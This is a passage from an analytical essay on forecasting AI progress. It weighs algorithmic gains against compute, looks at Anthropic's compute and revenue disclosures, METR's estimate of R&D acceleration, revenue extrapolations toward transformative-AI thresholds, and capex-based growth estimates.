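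He describes how to separate the two effects. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, then trains a better one in 2026 with improved methods and three times the compute. The lab calculates that its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. It then uses the new methods to train a model at the 2025 scale, and finds that the old methods would have needed only 2.5 times as much compute to match it, so 2.5 is the right figure for a forecast that assumes flat spending.

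Davidson thinks the bias is small because labs probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. This reasoning is weaker for outside estimates that compare models released years apart. A forecaster who takes a sixfold estimate from such a comparison and then assumes spending will stay flat should lower the estimate somewhat.

The best historical evidence that better methods alone can speed up progress comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Labs train them with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time these models emerged. Training compute had been growing at a roughly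 constant rate since 2010. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster progress that followed, concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because RL achieved so much with a fraction of total training compute.

However, Epoch AI points out in *AI in 2030* that researchers had predicted the need for something like reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning (RL) worked well only once the underlying models were large enough. RL also improves with more compute. A lab that had stopped scaling in 2020 might have had the idea for reasoning models but been unable to use it.

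### What Anthropic has disclosed

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. He proposed that labs use loss and other measures to set common limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own record and warned that loss does not reflect much of the recent progress.

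Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train them.

In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times as many as the largest at the time, which implies about 10²⁶ for 2025. Four- to fivefold growth would have taken the largest models to 4–5 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Anthropic was therefore advancing the frontier with less than a quarter of the compute that the trend implied.

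Data on individual models helps to explain how. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

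GPT-4.5, one of the first models trained well beyond the scale of GPT-4, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no improvement in loss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The comparison slightly overstates the contribution of algorithms, because loss does not reflect the compute that labs spend on RL, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer. Even so, a forecaster who followed only the size of pretraining runs would have missed the larger gains.

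Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But the figure applies to "most" models, and a reply to the post notes that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could exceed 10²⁶. If they do, Anthropic's biggest training runs may have stayed close to the historical trend while its smaller models became unusually efficient.

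Anthropic may also be unrepresentative. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their data. He also thinks progress could speed up further without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and this can be true even of a company whose models need so little of it. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s, which at 40% of full speed could have completed 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. Training ten models of that size a year would have occupied the chips for less than a month, leaving the rest of the year for research and other work.

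Most of the compute must therefore go to other work, mainly serving customers and running experiments to improve algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that large developers use 60–80% of their compute to run models instead of training them. The size of the final training run is a poor measure of what progress costs because it leaves out failed experiments. The disclosures weaken forecasts based on the size of training runs much more than those based on a lab's total compute.

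### METR's measurement of acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is the most direct outside study of how fast a lab is progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

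The main calculation compares how quickly scores on Anthropic's capability index rose before and after October 2025. METR found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

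METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert this guess into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone.

If the pace of AI progress doubles without faster growth in compute, spending accounts for a smaller share of that progress. If Anthropic's earlier progress matched the worked example, doubling its pace while compute grew at the same rate would cut spending's share from 34% to 17%. Taken literally, that doubling would also require algorithms to improve almost 150-fold a year, far more than even the rumoured tenfold.

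Effective compute is probably the wrong unit for such gains. Earlier studies measured it by how well models predict text, which misses improvements from RL. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, instead asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. Under that definition, AI experts gave a median 20% chance of effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

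The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI, and that its speedup came from large-scale RL. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had produced a further acceleration, one might expect some lab to have sped up twice, but each appears to have done so only once.

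Both explanations weaken the case for crediting the recent speedup to spending, but they differ on whether progress would keep accelerating. A lab can adopt RL only once, so catching up would give a one-time increase in pace. If AI assistance is the cause, better models should speed up the research that produces their successors. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

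AI assistance would also restore part of the link between spending and progress. AI agents run on chips, so a lab with more money can buy more research labour as well as larger experiments. METR's finding is about growth in training compute, and it doesn't show how much progress would slow if a lab could no longer afford to run as many agents.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders need for the effective-compute equation. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. The tests also consist mainly of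 well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top scores on many of them. METR's judgement is good evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much or why.

### Ideas or scale

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case for the importance of new ideas when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the second period, companies could reliably improve models by pretraining larger ones on more data. Sutskever argued that the data is finite and that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what AI can do. Models still generalise far worse than people, and he thinks fixing that will take new ideas.

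Sutskever also pointed out that earlier breakthroughs needed little hardware. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two graphics chips. The team that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64. He accepts that research needs some compute and that a lab with more of it can build a better product. He heads a company with far less compute than OpenAI or Google, so he has a commercial reason to believe ideas matter more than compute.

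In *AI in 2030*, by contrast, Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. It found little public evidence that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, roughly in line with the historical trend. Epoch AI agrees that scaling is getting harder because of the money, power and data it requires, but expects none of these to stop growth before 2030. Model-generated data could replace some of the human-written text that is running out.

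Epoch AI cites the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that the most effective methods in AI's history were general ones that made use of more computation. The transformer fits both this description and Sutskever's, since it took few chips to invent but became valuable because labs could scale it up. Epoch AI also reports that several leading researchers expect the missing ideas to arrive sooner than the hardware. If they are right, compute will limit the speed of progress, even though new ideas are essential. Epoch AI considers whether compute is the bottleneck a key uncertainty, and says capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if it is not.

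The evidence from 2026 supports part of each argument. Sutskever was right that methods would matter more than larger pretraining runs, at least at Anthropic. But the improvements came from companies with enormous computing budgets, so they don't show that a small lab could have achieved the same. *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's assessment suggests otherwise.

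A forecaster can allow for the dispute by using a range. In the worked example, spending accounts for 34% of progress if algorithms improve independently of compute, and 79% if their improvement depends entirely on compute. The evidence from Anthropic favours the lower half of that range for a temporary slowdown in spending, when labs would still have plenty of chips for experiments. It is much weaker evidence about a freeze lasting several years.

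Labs could narrow the range by publishing more data. Davidson wants them to report how well their newest methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would show how much algorithmic progress remains without extra compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute. If those reports separated experiments from final training runs and customer use, outsiders could test whether algorithmic progress rises and falls with the compute used for experiments.

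## Extrapolating AI revenue

Forecasting from revenue avoids having to estimate how much progress each dollar of compute buys. A forecaster chooses a level of revenue that would indicate transformative AI, assumes that revenue keeps multiplying by the same factor each year, and calculates when it will reach that level:

*years to threshold = ln(threshold / current revenue) / ln(yearly growth factor)*

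The AI Futures Project did this calculation in December 2025. Frontier AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. The threshold was $100 trillion, which is most of the world economy's output. Revenue had to grow 5,000-fold to reach it. If that growth continued, this would take ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 = 6.0 years, so revenue would reach the threshold at the end of 2031.

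By the end of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $149 billion. At the same growth rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion in 4.6 years, in mid-2031. If it only doubled each year, it would take 9.4 years, until early 2036. Although the starting figure had risen more than sevenfold in under a year, the mid-2031 date is only about six months earlier than the first calculation's, because that calculation already assumed very fast growth. About half of that six-month shift comes from correcting the first calculation's starting figure, which was too low because the two labs were already at about $30 billion when 2026 began.

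| Yearly growth | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.7 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 4.1-fold | 1.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 7.5-fold | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The growth rate matters far more than the starting figure. At 4.1-fold growth, doubling today's revenue brings every date forward by only six months.

### Where the $149 billion comes from

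Anthropic's share of the total is better documented because the company disclosed its finances in an S-1, the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The November amendment gives a run rate of $81 billion on 31 October, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Most of its revenue comes from usage, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so one busy month can raise the figure a great deal. Anthropic warns in the filing that holidays can also affect it, and that the run rate may include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its rules.

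Recognised revenue is what a company records in its accounts for services it has already provided. Anthropic recognised $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. The annual figure is lower than the run rate mainly because it averages revenue over July to September, while the run rate reflects October alone. The run rate is the better starting point for an extrapolation, but recognised revenue is a useful check on it.

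OpenAI's figure is much less certain. News outlets reported in late September that its run rate was approaching $70 billion, then in October that it was closer to $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the gap to accounting. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense (gross accounting). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net accounting). Mills says the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

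The gap seems too large for this to be the whole explanation. Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of what they sell, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Even if OpenAI made all its sales through partners on those terms, switching to gross accounting would raise $50 billion only to about $60 billion. The higher figure would also have to include sales from which OpenAI receives little or nothing. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure customers may be an example, since OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from those sales around April.

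*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) gives another possible explanation. One investor reportedly estimated the higher figure after OpenAI's chief financial officer said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Outlets had put the run rate at $40 billion in August, and 70% more than that is $68 billion. But the $40 billion figure was from after June and still included the Azure revenue. The lower figure of $50 billion is more consistent with OpenAI's other results. It implies a run rate of about $29 billion at the end of June, which fits the $6.7 billion that OpenAI reported for the second quarter.

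The $149 billion total combines Anthropic's $81 billion with the disputed $68 billion for OpenAI. Cloud partners accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so removing their 16% share of those sales would lower its run rate by about 8%, to $75 billion. Adding $50 billion for OpenAI would give a net total nearer $125 billion. Using this lower total delays the forecast by six weeks if revenue grows 4.1-fold each year, or three months if it doubles each year. Mixing gross and net figures in one series would cause a larger error. For example, comparing OpenAI's $29 billion in June with $68 billion in September would make its revenue appear to more than double in a quarter.

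### The speed-up, the slowdown and October

Combined figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are a better guide to growth than Anthropic's alone, because part of Anthropic's rise came from overtaking OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two labs' combined run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth therefore sped up from 3.1-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and then to an annual rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026.

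Anthropic's run rate shows the change during 2026 more clearly. Willison (2026) collected the company's announcements up to May, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the figure for July. The September figure is Ehsan's calculation.

| Date | Run rate, $ billions | Approximate monthly growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | – |
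| Early April 2026 | 30 | 45% |
| May 2026 | 47 | 40% |
| End of July 2026 | 65 | 14% |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | 4–5% |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | 14% |

The growth rates before and after May are rough, because Anthropic said only that it had passed $47 billion earlier that month.

The quarterly accounts show the slowdown less clearly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. But much of the third-quarter increase came from customers who had signed up or expanded their use in the spring and were now paying for a full quarter. The run rate grew only about 9% between the end of July and the end of September, a pace that would multiply it by about 1.7 in a year.

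Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, noticed the slowdown before Anthropic published its September-quarter results in its filing. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026), he divided the $65 billion run rate by 12 to get July revenue of $5.4 billion. Subtracting that from reported third-quarter revenue implied little growth in August and September. He was right that growth had slowed but probably exaggerated how much. Anthropic reached the $65 billion run rate only at the end of July, so it must have earned less than $5.4 billion that month, which implies more growth afterwards than he calculated.

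Blodget suggested several causes, including a quiet August, a shortage of computing capacity and customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. A capacity shortage would explain why Anthropic bought so much expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which it would have had less reason to do if demand had weakened. The October rebound fits either a seasonal lull or the arrival of new capacity, and it makes a lasting fall in demand less likely. However, one month is too short to establish a new trend, and the filing warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

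### Will growth slow as revenue rises?

The formula assumes constant growth, and Erdil argues for longer timelines mainly by rejecting that assumption. In April 2025 he extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry and publishes accounts every quarter. He derived his $20 trillion threshold from US wages. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion. He multiplied this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then lowered the result to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

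Constant exponential growth would have taken Nvidia's annual revenue to $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. For the AI industry, Erdil chose a growth path between these two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He gave full automation of remote work within ten years about a 30% chance.

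Projections for the two labs depend heavily on Erdil's slowdown. If revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, it doubles in about six months. If the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. Seven doublings would raise revenue from $149 billion to $19 trillion. That takes 3.4 years at a constant growth rate but almost 13 years with Erdil's slowdown, including more than four years for the last doubling.

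His precedent is the internet. Revenue at internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. By his count, it has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1999 would have been badly wrong, even though the internet went on to change most industries.

The labs' results since April 2025 do not so far fit the slowdown Erdil forecast. Their combined revenue has doubled more than four times since the start of 2025, which by his forecast should have cut its growth rate by about four-fifths, but the rate rose at least until the summer of 2026. This does not refute his forecast for the industry, because two companies can grow quickly by taking a larger share of the industry's revenue.

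Erdil's finding that revenue per chip was flat still held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had the equivalent of 2.9 million H100s at that point. Their combined revenue was $30 billion, or about $10,000 per chip, the same as Erdil's industry-wide figure. If their compute has kept quadrupling each year, they were earning roughly $13,000–16,000 per chip by October 2026, depending on the accounting. Better models, higher prices and a larger share of chips serving customers could all have contributed to the increase.

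You and Bye describe revenue growth as a series of spurts. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, when its models were a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents seem to have started another spurt around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If this pattern holds, long-run growth depends on how many capability thresholds remain, such as AI that can run large projects or do most office work.

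Adoption can also keep revenue rising without further progress in capabilities. You and Bye argue that if the two labs pass $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities then stop improving. A year of revenue growth therefore doesn't necessarily indicate progress towards transformative AI.

### Tying revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, addresses this by replacing years with points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At tenfold revenue for every 15 points, the formula for the leading developer's revenue is:

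*future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)*

A forecaster using this method first predicts how quickly the index will rise, based on the growth of compute and the pace of research. The formula converts the predicted index into revenue. The forecaster then guesses how much the leading developer will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and the model calculates the date when predicted revenue reaches that amount.

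At the time, the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies that revenue would grow tenfold each year. If a shortage of data centres slowed the rise to 10 points, revenue would grow 4.6-fold. If AI assistance sped up research and the index rose by 20 points, revenue would grow more than 21-fold. A forecast that extrapolated revenue by date would miss either change until it appeared in the accounts.

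Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assumed a current rate of only five- to sevenfold. They expected a slowdown soon, partly because a lab can raise revenue not only by improving capability but also by giving customers a larger share of its chips or earning a higher margin on each answer. Those last two can't continue indefinitely, because the lab's chips are limited and competitors limit its prices. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, five- to sevenfold growth means revenue rises tenfold about every 18–21 points instead of every 15.

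Even that assumption looks high after the summer. Between the end of July and the end of October, Anthropic's run rate grew at a pace of 2.4 times a year, though the pace in October alone was close to five times a year.

The method still requires judgement about the threshold and the other parts of the model. In August the three forecasters used all their evidence to give median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

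### A trillion dollars by the end of 2027?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund focused on AI, forecast in late 2026 that AI revenue would reach a run rate of $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For the two labs, that means growing from $149 billion by about 14.6% a month for 14 months, or 5.1-fold a year. Recent growth rates give very different results:

| If both labs grow at the pace of | Monthly growth | Run rate at end of 2027 | Reaches $1 trillion |
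|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 7.6% | $420 billion | December 2028 |
| OpenAI's forecast for the last quarter of 2026 | 11.9% | $720 billion | March 2028 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 alone | 14% | $930 billion | January 2028 |
| Both labs, January to August 2026 | 18.3% | $1.56 trillion | October 2027 |

OpenAI expects its revenue run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, and Reuters' sources expect Anthropic's to reach $100 billion. If both are right, the combined run rate will be $170 billion, 5.7 times what it was a year before. To meet Aschenbrenner's forecast, it would then have to grow 5.9-fold in 2027, slightly more than in 2026, which would be the labs' fastest year so far.

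Computing capacity is another constraint. If the labs' compute quadruples each year and revenue per chip stays the same, their run rate will be about $750 billion at the end of 2027. To reach $1 trillion, they would also need to earn a third more from each chip. They seem to have achieved at least that increase in 2026, so the forecast is possible, but another summer like the last one would rule it out. Reaching $1 trillion in 2028 looks more likely.

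The constraint will tighten when the labs can no longer raise their share of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI thinks this could also slow their revenue growth. Extending 4.1-fold growth to $100 trillion assumes either that chip production accelerates enormously or that each chip becomes far more valuable.

### Price cuts and double counting

Revenue is usage multiplied by price, so when prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than usage. If the price of a given amount of work falls by three-quarters in a year, usage has to grow 16-fold for revenue to grow fourfold. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and quarterly growth 52% instead of 47%, so price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown.

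This calculation assumes that customers would have used as much at the old prices, but some of them probably used more because prices fell. A 20% price cut raises revenue only if it increases use by more than 25%. Whether it does depends on how much work customers have that was previously too expensive to give to an AI. If they have a lot of it, cheaper models can keep revenue growing for years.

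The reason for a price cut also matters. A lab can lower prices and keep its margin if it finds a cheaper way to run its models, which is a sign of technical progress, but it may also lower prices to match a competitor without having made any progress. Measuring use directly does not fully solve the problem, because labs usually count it in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Reasoning models use many tokens to answer one question, so token counts can grow faster than the amount of useful work.

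Double counting, by contrast, makes the industry look larger than it is. Suppose a customer pays a software start-up $100 for a coding assistant, and the start-up pays Anthropic $60 to run it. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $160, although the customer spent only $100. Adding Nvidia's chip sales would count some of that money again, and would also include chip purchases funded by investors rather than customers.

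Adding up only OpenAI and Anthropic avoids most of this double counting, because they sell few services to each other. The bigger problem is that their total leaves out the rest of the industry. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research company Exponential View that the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. That was well above the two labs' combined revenue even two months later. The omission affects long-run forecasts less than its size suggests. Starting from a larger total would bring the dates forward, but a market that includes slower-growing companies would also need a lower growth rate, which would push them back.

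### Choosing a threshold

If AI is worth more to customers than they pay for it, it could transform the economy well before its revenue reaches $100 trillion. In a 2025 response to Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as AI companies earn. On that guess, AI would account for 20% of the US economy, or about $6 trillion, when the companies' US revenue reached $600 billion.

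Greenblatt started from $20 billion of revenue in 2025 and assumed that half came from the United States and that revenue would keep tripling each year. That gave a date in the first half of 2029. Starting instead from the $149 billion of October 2026, the same assumptions give autumn 2028, or late 2029 if revenue only doubles each year.

The multiplier of ten is the weakest part of the calculation. It would be too high if AI mostly replaces products that people already buy, since AI revenue would then displace other companies' revenue. Greenblatt considered multipliers of three and five, which would delay the forecast date by up to about a year if revenue triples each year. He gave roughly a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least exponentially to $600 billion before 2030. He disliked the method and thought it mainly showed that very short timelines were plausible.

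Erdil's threshold may instead be too high. It is based on AI companies earning as much as the workers they replace, but competition could force them to charge far less. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of today's wages, the companies would earn $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion. Revenue would reach the lower figure 1.6 years sooner if it grew 4.1-fold a year, or 3.3 years sooner if it doubled each year.

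No one can tell from revenue alone whether an AI is transformative, so a forecaster can use a range of revenue thresholds. Revenue would take 3.3 years to grow from $1 trillion to $100 trillion if it grew 4.1-fold each year, or 6.6 years if it doubled each year.

Revenue could also become misleading just before an important breakthrough. A lab whose AI greatly speeds up its research might keep that system for internal use and move chips away from customers to run more copies of it. Its sales would slow or even fall while its progress accelerated. A forecaster who saw only the accounts could mistake the slowdown for weakening demand.

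## Inferring expected growth from company spending and market prices

Economists call it revealed preference when they infer what people believe or want from what they choose. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, and its shareholders require a 15% return. The chips must earn about $40 billion a year to be worth buying, so unless the managers expect to lose money, they must expect the chips to earn at least that much. Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning to the capital spending of the five technology companies they track, and estimate how much growth the companies expect from AI.

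### From capex to a productivity gain

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector depends on its productivity and its capital:

*output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)*

Companies add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. With this formula, the most profitable amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as many data centres. A forecaster can therefore work backwards from growth in capital to the productivity gain that would justify it.

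The calculation starts with the capital that existed before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation a year, that implies a capital stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion.

Suppose productivity then jumps by a factor F, so that the companies want capital of 620 × F. Between 2024 and 2027 they have to pay for three things: replacing a quarter of the old capital in the first year, expanding from 620 to 620 × F, and replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Adding these up gives:

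*total investment = 620 × (0.25 + F − 1 + 0.75F) = 620 × (1.75F − 0.75)*

Actual and projected capex for the four years comes to $2,452 billion. Solving for F gives:

*F = (2452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7*

The companies are therefore spending as if AI had made their capital about 2.7 times as productive. The required return does not appear in the formula, because it affects the old and new capital stocks equally. Other inputs matter more:

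| Assumption | Productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 2.7 |
| 2027 capex stays at the 2026 level of $755 billion | 2.4 |
| Equipment lasts six years instead of four | 2.3 |
| Both of these changes | 2.1 |
| Only half of 2022 capex was for AI, and other capex stays flat | 4.4 |

The assumed life of equipment affects the estimate because longer-lived equipment implies a larger capital stock before the boom, so the same spending expands that stock by a smaller proportion. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 when they lower depreciation to 15%, but they keep 2.7 as their main estimate because they argue that it represents a real change in productivity and should not depend on accounting conventions. This argument is hard to defend, since the 2.7 came from the same formula and also relied on an assumed depreciation rate.

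The factor of 4.4 applies to a sector half the size, so it has the same effect on GDP even though it looks like a much bigger boom. In both cases, the effect depends on how much the companies spend beyond the 2022 level.

### From productivity to GDP

In the model, the AI sector produced about 3.1% of US output before the boom. Multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP, or roughly $1.3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $149 billion in October 2026, though this is not directly comparable because the model's AI sector includes everything the five companies did with their capital, from advertising to Amazon's warehouses. Still, most of the expected gain has yet to appear in the leading labs' sales.

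Most of the $1.3 trillion also comes from an assumption about capital's share of the AI sector's income. The buildout adds about $1.05 trillion of capital, which has to earn around $420 billion a year to cover a 15% return and 25% depreciation. In the model, capital receives a third of the sector's output, a standard figure for a whole economy, so the output required is three times the $420 billion. Data centres employ few people, so capital's true share may be much higher. At 60%, the same investment would require only $700 billion of extra output, or about 3% of GDP.

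Wachter and Wachter then ask what would happen if similar productivity jumps followed. They assume a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 and the same in 2030, which gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

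These gains come on top of ordinary growth. The paper's introduction gives growth in the singularity scenario as about 40 percentage points, but its abstract, results and conclusion give 58. The higher figure is right, because if output outside the AI sector stays constant while AI grows from 3.1% to 38.7% of GDP, total GDP rises by 58%.

The scenarios' names also exaggerate the growth they describe. By the paper's figures, GDP per person in Britain rose 1.7-fold during the first Industrial Revolution, between 1760 and 1840. Only the singularity scenario comes close to that, although in seven years instead of 80. The "transformative" scenario would be an extraordinary boom but fall well short of transformative AI as forecasters usually define it.

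### What the budgets do not show

Only the first jump comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance of further jumps to represent maximum uncertainty, citing the wide range of published AI forecasts. Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives an average gain of 26% of GDP, of which the investment data account for about five points. With a 10% yearly chance of another jump, the average falls to 8.5%. The larger figures therefore mostly reflect the assumed 50% chance rather than company budgets.

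The model also assumes that managers did not expect further jumps when they set their budgets for 2024 to 2027. This is unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges, because companies build data centres partly for systems that do not exist yet. The paper says that dropping the assumption would make the first jump "somewhat" smaller, but the difference could be large. If managers had expected a 50% chance of another jump each year, the same capital growth would imply a first jump of only about 1.9-fold. Two more jumps of that size would add about 18% to GDP instead of 58%.

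Lab leaders have forecast far more growth than the budgets imply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by about 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the output of the AI sector in their model after the first jump, and reaching it would take roughly three more jumps.

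At the other extreme, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Acemoglu started from the tasks AI can perform, while Wachter and Wachter started from what companies spend. The 5% in their moderate scenario is seven or eight times as large, but part of it comes from having more capital. With capital held fixed, the first jump would add only about 2.9% to GDP, around four times Acemoglu's figure.

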